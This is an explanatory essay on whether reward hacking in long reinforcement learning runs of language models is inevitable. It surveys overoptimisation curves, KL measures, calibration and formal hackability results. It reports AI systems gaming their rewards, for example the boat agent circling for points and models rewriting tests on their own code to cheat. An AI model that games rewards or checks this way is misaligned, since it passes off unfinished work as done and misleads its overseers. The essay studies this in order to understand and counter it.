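# Is Reward Hacking Inevitable in Long Reinforcement Learning Runs, and Do Countermeasures Only Delay It?

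## The training loop, the imperfect reward, and what "inevitable" could mean

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score in training without serving the goal the score is meant to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Language model developers widely adopted these methods after 2022 to make their models more helpful in conversation. Since late 2024, they have also used them in much longer training runs on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers.

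Some of these runs are very long. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). That computing goes into finding responses that score higher, but the score only approximates what the designers want. Some researchers conclude that reward hacking is inevitable in a long enough run, and that the usual countermeasures only delay it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "inevitable".

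### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call the model, seen as this set of probabilities, the policy. Each step of training does three things:

1. The training program takes a batch of prompts and draws several responses to each from the current policy.
2. It gives every response a score.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

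The next step draws its responses from the adjusted policy. Lambert notes that on tasks with checkable answers, a run may go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

"High-scoring" usually means high relative to other responses to the same prompt. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the push on a response is (q − μ)/σ, where q is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. If one of 16 sampled responses scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful response is almost four standard deviations above the mean, and training raises its probability sharply. If all 16 receive the same score, there is no push. The formula uses only the score, not how the response earned it. It also cannot reinforce a behaviour that none of the sampled responses shows.

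### Two kinds of proxy reward

The true reward is how well a response does what the designers want. They can rarely measure it in full, so training maximises a substitute called the proxy reward, which usually takes one of two forms.

A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns to give each response a number r that accounts for their choices. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

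P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that judges will split evenly between them. When one response leads by 1, it predicts that 73% of judges will prefer that response, and a lead of 3 raises the figure to 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. Once fitted, the network can score any text, but its scores may be far off for text unlike anything the judges compared.

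An automatic checker is a program whose verdict serves as the reward, known in the literature as a "verifiable reward". Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of the primes below 20, where the checker extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the code and tests three values. These verdicts are exact for what they cover, but three tests leave every other input unchecked, and matching the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, because a sound proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

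An imperfect proxy can be harmless. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every response correctly, even though its scores are all wrong. Errors become harmful when they favour the wrong responses.

### The boat that would not finish the race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming they would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

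The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. The proxy reward was points, and the true reward was finishing the race. Circling the lagoon was the exploit, a particular behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the task.

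The learning had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) observed that rewarding the boat for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. More training on the same reward therefore could not have brought the boat back to the course.

The related term overoptimisation is narrower and refers to the stage of a run when the proxy reward is still rising but the true reward is falling. An exploit can exist without overoptimisation, since a behaviour may raise the score without changing real performance.

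### Measuring how hard the proxy is pushed

Debating long runs requires a measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training has optimised for the proxy. Researchers use KL divergence, the n in best-of-n sampling, and the number of training steps.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. For each possible response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, then average these logarithms using the policy's own probabilities:

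KL = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training raises A to 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is much larger when training makes a rare response common. If A had started at 0.01, the same final policy would have a divergence of 3.82 nats, about ten times as large.

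Best-of-n draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or less if several responses tie. That gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went as far as n = 60,000, which is still only 10 nats. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs, by contrast, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

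A conversion table can't account for the whole difference, because KL also counts changes in the policy that have nothing to do with reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve true performance and to damage it, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. Wahi gives a small counterexample to the idea that a policy with a higher KL from its starting point exploits the proxy more. Three responses start out equally likely and are all worthless, but the proxy wrongly rewards the second. A policy that moves to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL of 0.28 nats from the starting point and produces the exploit 15% of the time. One that moves to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 has a KL of only 0.013 nats, about twenty times less, but produces the exploit 40% of the time.

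Step counts from one run also don't transfer well to another. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Even with the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt or the order of the prompts changed when exploits took over. Takeover came 96.6% later on average with four prompt orders chosen to delay it than with four ordinary ones. A report that a run was safe for 200 steps is therefore of little use without the rest of the training setup.

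### Three claims inside one word

Statements of inevitability are easy to find. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimisation under information bottlenecks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls it "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" where the reward is a learned model of human preferences, but describes training with automatic checkers as less prone to it. At least three different claims are in play:

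1. The policy that maximises an imperfect proxy reward is bad by the true reward.
2. A real run, of finite length, gets close enough to that policy for it to matter.
3. Countermeasures move the onset of reward hacking but not the end state.

A worked example from Wahi shows how the first can hold while the second stays open. A model has five possible responses:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
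|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The starting model earns an average true reward of 0.31. The policy that maximises the proxy always gives response e and earns 0.10, so claim 1 holds. Wahi then calculated the best policies under a KL penalty, which penalises drifting from the starting model, and weakened the penalty in stages. True reward rose to about 0.67 and then fell, but it was still 0.40 at the weakest penalty in the series. Best-of-n, with n up to 4,096, used the same flawed proxy, but true reward fell almost to 0.10. Whether a result counts as "bad" also depends on the baseline, since 0.40 is better than the starting model but worse than the peak.

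Claim 1 concerns an ideal optimum, so we can settle it mathematically for a given reward without any training. A proof covering a broad class of proxies would support it, as would a direct calculation for one proxy, like the one for response e. A proxy that makes mistakes among lower-scoring responses but whose top-scoring responses are all good would count against it, such as a test suite that only correct programs can pass in full. Wahi makes a related objection to the compression argument, that a single number can lose much of the information and still keep the ordering a particular task needs.

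Claim 2 is about what training finds, and only experiments can test it. It would be supported by a run of ordinary length in which an exploit comes to dominate, or in which an independent measure of quality (human review, hidden tests) falls below its earlier level. Long runs in which an exploit was available but never took hold would count against it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a result in this direction. The group's first attempts to elicit reward hacking through reinforcement learning, mainly in Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, failed. How much such a failure counts against the claim depends on how rare the exploit was initially. The standard SimHack set-up draws 256 responses per step, or 51,200 over 200 steps. An exploit with a fixed probability of one in a million per response would turn up in about one such run in twenty, and in the other nineteen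 there would be no exploit for training to reinforce. A longer run or a more capable model could turn out differently.

Claim 3 is a generalisation about countermeasures, so one method that holds reward hacking at a low and stable rate would refute it. To support it, researchers would have to show that many different methods eventually reach the same rate of reward hacking as untreated runs. Both tests require a valid measure of reward hacking.

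### Onset and end state

The onset is the training step at which an exploit becomes common. Deng and colleagues place it at the first step where at least half of sampled responses exhibit reward hacking. The end state is the level at which the rate of reward hacking settles if training continues.

Suppose the rate of reward hacking in an untreated run passes 50% at step 100 and levels off at 95%. With a countermeasure, the rate is still close to zero at step 150. It might pass 50% at step 200 and climb to the same 95%, or it might stay near zero for good. Someone who stops the run at step 150 can't tell which would happen, only that any onset would come later.

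Published onset figures can hide this uncertainty. When a run never reached the halfway line, Deng and colleagues recorded its final step as the onset. This works for predicting onset, but it gives the same number to a run that crossed the line at the very end and one that never would have. One of their eight test recipes used a learning rate less than half the usual one, and their predictions for it had an error of exactly zero, probably because nearly all of those runs finished without crossing the line. If so, the data can't show whether the lower learning rate prevented the exploit or only slowed it down.

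Reports on countermeasures often have the same limit. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that confining each training update to directions taken from a clean run "delays shortcut exploitation" and better preserves performance on the task. This result is about when reward hacking starts, so it fits claim 3 and the opposite view equally well.

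A falling rate of reward hacking also does not prove that the hacking has stopped for good. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed models that could rewrite the tests for their own code. The models first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to solving the problems properly, and later cheated successfully. If training had stopped in the middle phase, the models would have appeared to recover without any countermeasure.

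Showing that a countermeasure only delays reward hacking therefore requires training with and without it until the rate of hacking levels off. The rate should stay flat for longer than any delay the countermeasure could plausibly have caused, and do so across several repeated runs, because the onset varies by chance. This takes a lot of compute. A single run with the larger of the two models in the SimHack experiments took about 49 GPU hours, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took some 3,000 times as many, on faster chips. If a developer will stop at a fixed step anyway, delaying hacking past that step is as good as preventing it, but this may no longer hold if the next run is longer.

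## How true performance rises and then falls as the proxy is pushed

To find out whether real training damages true performance, researchers have to measure the true reward throughout a run. This is very expensive with human judges, who would have to compare thousands of responses at every stage and start again for each new reward model. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead, and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised against the smaller ones. As optimisation went on, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Most later work on overoptimisation builds on these curves.

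### A reward model in place of the judges

The stand-in is called the gold reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and held back a tenth for testing.
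3. They trained proxy reward models on the rest, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised against each proxy, with best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others, and scored the results with the gold model.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1 and set the starting model's average to 0, so a score above 0 is an improvement over the starting model.

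The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was the correct answer, "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, a little higher than the correct answer's.

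The pothole also shows a limit of the design, which counts the gold model's own mistakes as truth. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out a further source of overoptimisation, the gap between the labels and what people really want.

### Two formulas for the curve

The formulas use d = √KL, the square root of the policy's divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score is:

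- for best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·ln d)

α and β are fitted numbers that depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α makes the gain grow faster, and a larger β makes the curve turn down sooner. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of a run.

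True performance peaks where the slope of the gain is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain equals βd. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times as far out as the peak. Since KL is the square of d, the gain returns to zero at four times the peak KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

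This example uses the round numbers α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 in the reinforcement learning formula, not values from the experiments.

| KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.39 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 |

The curve is flat near the top. Going from 55 to 100 nats removes only 6% of the gain, so overshooting the peak slightly does little harm, but continuing to 403 nats removes the entire gain.

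Training steps are the more useful unit for long runs. In these runs, KL grew with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the formula held throughout, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would have lost its entire gain by about step 2,700.

That calculation extrapolates the formula, which shouldn't be extrapolated much further. Beyond the point of zero gain, both formulas keep falling without limit, but a real policy can do no worse than give the worst possible response every time. The fits therefore support the claim that ordinary optimisation can pass the peak, but we can't use them to predict the end state of a run.

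### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the fall. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fit every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Because α/β sits in an exponent, a modest change in β moves the peak a long way. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 to 403 nats and raises the best gain from 1.48 to 3.01. A larger proxy therefore gives a later and higher peak, but in the fitted formula the curve still turns down eventually at any proxy size, since it does so for any β above zero.

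Later work suggests that larger proxies help because they lose accuracy more slowly during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracked the accuracy of two proxy reward models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, while policies trained against them to summarise posts. The smaller one lost accuracy much faster, which a test before training would have missed because the two performed about equally well at first.

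With a proxy of 12 million parameters, training on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going over the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early.

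The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. Their policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too, although one might have expected a more capable policy to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) likewise found that, with a fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average improvement from training shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters.

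Two policy sizes provide little evidence for a general rule. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for models that can. Today's leading models are far more capable than a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, so the policy-size result is the least safe to generalize to them.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

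Some training methods do without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons. It relies on a fact about KL penalties: with a penalty of strength β, the policy that best trades reward against drift gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β·ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The policy's probabilities can therefore serve as the reward. DPO fits them to the recorded choices, just as developers fit a reward model.

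Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation occurs even when no reward model scores new text during training. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which differ in the loss they minimise. They tried seven penalty strengths for each. In place of the gold score, they used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

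Win rates rose and then fell with all three methods. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse while their KL kept growing. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

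Here the smaller models overoptimised sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of it almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size had almost no effect, because in these methods the policy is also the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and larger proxies delayed the fall in the earlier experiments.

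The cause of the fall is slightly different in DPO. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities the policy gives the two responses in a comparison. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, the starting model gives A and B equal probability, and the data contain one judgement for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability then minimises the loss. It might split its probability evenly between A and B, or give almost all of it to C, which no one judged. In small test problems, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability onto responses outside the data.

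*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the test with policies trained to write stories. At each step, the current policy wrote two new stories per prompt, and a language model judge picked the better one. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge that agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size that reasoned before deciding, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 points and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy whose judge had no special training never reached 803 but was ahead at step 460, with 542, so which judge looked better depended on when the run stopped.

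A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a proxy under optimisation. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges led to a higher peak in true performance in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for policies rewarded against a written list of criteria and tested on material unlike their training prompts.

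### How much gain a set of comparisons allows

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from the starting model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min( ln M, K )

While K is below ln M, drift limits the gain and the gain grows with √K, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K is well above ln M, the data limit the gain, and pushing the proxy harder does not increase it.

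They derive this from a simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with an independent true reward from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of them suitable. The comparisons cover M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The starting policy also chooses without knowledge of the rewards, so it earns μ on average. Whatever use a policy makes of the comparisons, its gain over μ can't exceed

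σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof sets two separate ceilings and takes the lower one.

The ceiling from drift uses a general inequality. If a new distribution has a KL divergence of at most K from an old one, then for any quantity f,

average of f under the new ≤ K + ln( average of e^f under the old )

Let f be t times (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy the reward is normally distributed, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

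The data limits the achievable reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at μ. At best, a policy picks the highest-reward response of the 2pM every time. The best of k draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln k) on average, and a similar argument limits the policy's expected gain over μ to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

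Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable proxy can reach this level, up to a constant factor. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which gives their full order from worst to best. The same growth rate holds when the judges are noisy.

Adding data raises the ceiling only slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt (pM) from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by 38%, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The drift worth allowing rises from 7.6 to 14.5 nats.

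To test the law, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score over all values of n. A straight line in √ln M fitted these peaks well, with R² (the share of the variation a fit explains) between 0.947 and 0.992. The fit remained good when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

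The evidence is strong for slow, logarithmic growth and weaker for the square root of the logarithm. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √ln M had an R² of 0.992, against 0.990 for ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted that proxy slightly better than √ln M. The two are hard to tell apart because ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, however, √ln M predicted significantly better.

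The test also leaves out policy training. Aouad and colleagues tried best-of-n and reweighting, which gives each of the 8,192 sampled responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. Both methods only choose among responses the starting model has already written. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to 8 nats, while reinforcement learning can go much further and reach text the starting model would practically never write. Aouad and colleagues name policy training and human preferences as next steps. Because they picked each peak by looking at the gold scores, the law describes how high the peak is, not what happens after it.

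### Why limited data alone does not cause the fall

In Aouad and colleagues' model, the ceiling goes flat once K passes the limit set by the data. It doesn't come down, and a step in their proof explains why. The proxy in their construction gives each response its correct average: the mean of the true reward over everything that is still possible given the comparisons. A proxy with this property is calibrated. For any policy that chooses using only the prompt and the comparison data,

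expected true reward = expected proxy reward

The policy has no information about the rewards beyond the data, so the expected true reward of whatever it picks, given the data, is by definition that response's proxy score. Averaging over its picks gives the equality.

Allowing more drift keeps every earlier policy available to the optimiser, so the best expected proxy reward can only rise or stay level. Because of the equality, the true reward does the same when the proxy is calibrated, and the data ceiling limits how far it can rise. Performance therefore rises and then levels off, even in a long run. Aouad and colleagues warn that too much drift risks overoptimisation, but with the proxy they construct, the extra drift is merely wasted. True reward falls only if the proxy is miscalibrated, and limited data alone isn't enough to cause the fall. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't always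 have a bad optimum.

This condition concerns averages, so a favoured response can still turn out badly. It is also hard to meet. Suppose that true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy's score is the true reward plus a random error. For the 99% of responses that resemble the training data, the error has a variance of 0.25. For the other 1%, which are unfamiliar, it has a variance of 9. The average true reward at a given score is then 0.8 times the score for familiar responses, but only 0.1 times the score for unfamiliar ones.

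- Among 16 draws there is usually no unfamiliar response. The top score is about 2, and the expected true reward is about 1.6.
- Among 10,000 draws about 100 are unfamiliar. One of them almost always has the top score, which is about 8, and the expected true reward is only about 0.8.

A calibrated proxy would discount the unfamiliar responses and pick a familiar one with a score of about 4.3 and an expected true reward of about 3.4. Both proxies use the same information, but true performance falls with the raw scores because they give unreliable estimates the same weight as reliable ones.

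Gao and colleagues interpret their curves in much the same way. If the error is normally distributed and equally large for all responses, the gold score is a fixed fraction of the proxy score and must keep rising with it. This kind of noise lowers α but can't produce a peak. They attribute most of β to responses outside the range where the proxy learned its rules. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also rescaled each proxy after the experiments so that its confidence matched the gold model's on held-out comparisons. This changed the units of the proxy score, but the gold score still fell. The proxy has to be calibrated on the responses that optimisation produces, and checking it on the starting model's responses can't guarantee that.

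Miscalibration doesn't always do harm either, as Wahi's example of a proxy with a constant error showed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which errors matter for best-of-n. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at rank u. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

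∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the factor n·u^(n−1) puts more weight on the top-ranked responses. At n = 64, about half the weight is on the top 1%. Best-of-n can get worse only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that a higher score goes with a lower true reward. If Q falls only at the very top, the effect isn't visible until n is large enough to put substantial weight there.

When the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and the true reward is bounded, the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, true reward keeps rising towards its maximum. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common still, it eventually returns to the starting model's average. If the errors are largest for bad responses, true reward can fall below that average even when the errors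 are normally distributed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) also includes steady improvement among the possible outcomes in its theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

Accuracy at the top of the ranking also matters for policies under a KL penalty. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates what happens when a proxy ranks most responses correctly but reverses the order of the best ones. Results look acceptable at low KL and collapse as KL grows. In the paper's model, a proxy that reverses the top half eventually leads to a policy that always gives a median-quality response, no better than the starting model's average. A proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly but misjudges the rest comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL.

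Gui and colleagues checked how often real reward models have this defect by testing 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a Python programming test, the top eighth of responses by score were worse than average. With one reward model, accuracy clearly rose and then fell, peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the first extra response onwards.

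So a fall was the exception at this level of pressure. But best-of-32 is only about 2.5 nats, and Gui and colleagues prove that a pool of responses can't rule out a downturn at values of n larger than the pool. These data therefore can't show whether the other 59 combinations would keep improving or turn down later.

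## The arguments that a fixed imperfect reward must fail

Unlike these experiments, a proof can cover any amount of optimisation, so several groups have looked for conditions under which an imperfect reward must fail. Some show only that the proxy and true rewards rank some pair of policies differently, while others show that true performance ends up as bad as it can be. Each result depends on assumptions that may not hold for a language model in training.

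### Rewards that never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise whatever path training takes. Let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. This is always the case when the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, because optimizing the proxy then also optimizes the true reward. It is also always the case when the proxy is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, but such a proxy can neither mislead training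 nor guide it.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms and earns the sum of their values.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone: proxy 1, true 1. Bedroom and kitchen: proxy 0, true 2 |
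| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, and any one room at most 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 2.5. Kitchen alone: proxy 1, true 3 |

Leaving out a room or ignoring differences in value can therefore be harmless, depending on the numbers. But the table covers only policies in which the robot always cleans the same rooms. If the robot can choose at random, even the proxy in the first row is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the whole house on 40% of days and nothing on the others earns an average proxy reward of 0.8 and an average true reward of 1.2. The first policy is therefore better according to the proxy, but worse according to the true reward.

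The same trick works against any imperfect proxy. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy must be best under both rewards, and some policy worst under both. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Under each reward, every policy scores the same as the mixture for some λ between 0 and 1, which we can call the policy's position. If a policy's two positions differ, the mixture halfway between them beats it under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable, contradicting the assumption. The positions must therefore match for every policy, which makes the two rewards equivalent. In the example, cleaning only the attic is at 1/2 under the proxy and 1/3 under the true reward, and the 40% mixture lies between them.

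This short proof covers policies that can choose a plan at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose an action at random at every step, and for any set of these policies containing at least one whose probabilities can all shift slightly without leaving the set. One such set is all the policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, so the result still holds when low-scoring policies are ruled out.

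For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies swap places in the ranking. They must tie before they swap, and the reward at the first tie ranks some policies as equal that the true reward ranked differently, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. The robot's eight fixed cleaning plans are a finite set. A language model is closer to the continuous case, because training shifts its probabilities by small amounts.

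Hackability is a weak property, though. The proxy in the last row of the table is hackable, but cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both that proxy and the true reward. So the theorem doesn't establish claim 1, that maximising an imperfect proxy produces a bad policy. The definition also counts tiny reversals, and reversals between policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their result does mean that no useful but imperfect proxy is safe for every path training could take through the space of policies.

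### When the reward leaves something out

Showing that the optimum itself is bad requires an assumption about how the true reward and the proxy compete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) assumes scarcity. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy counts only some of these attributes, and an optimiser raises the proxy as far as possible.

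If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

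| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting level. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers true utility by 12%.

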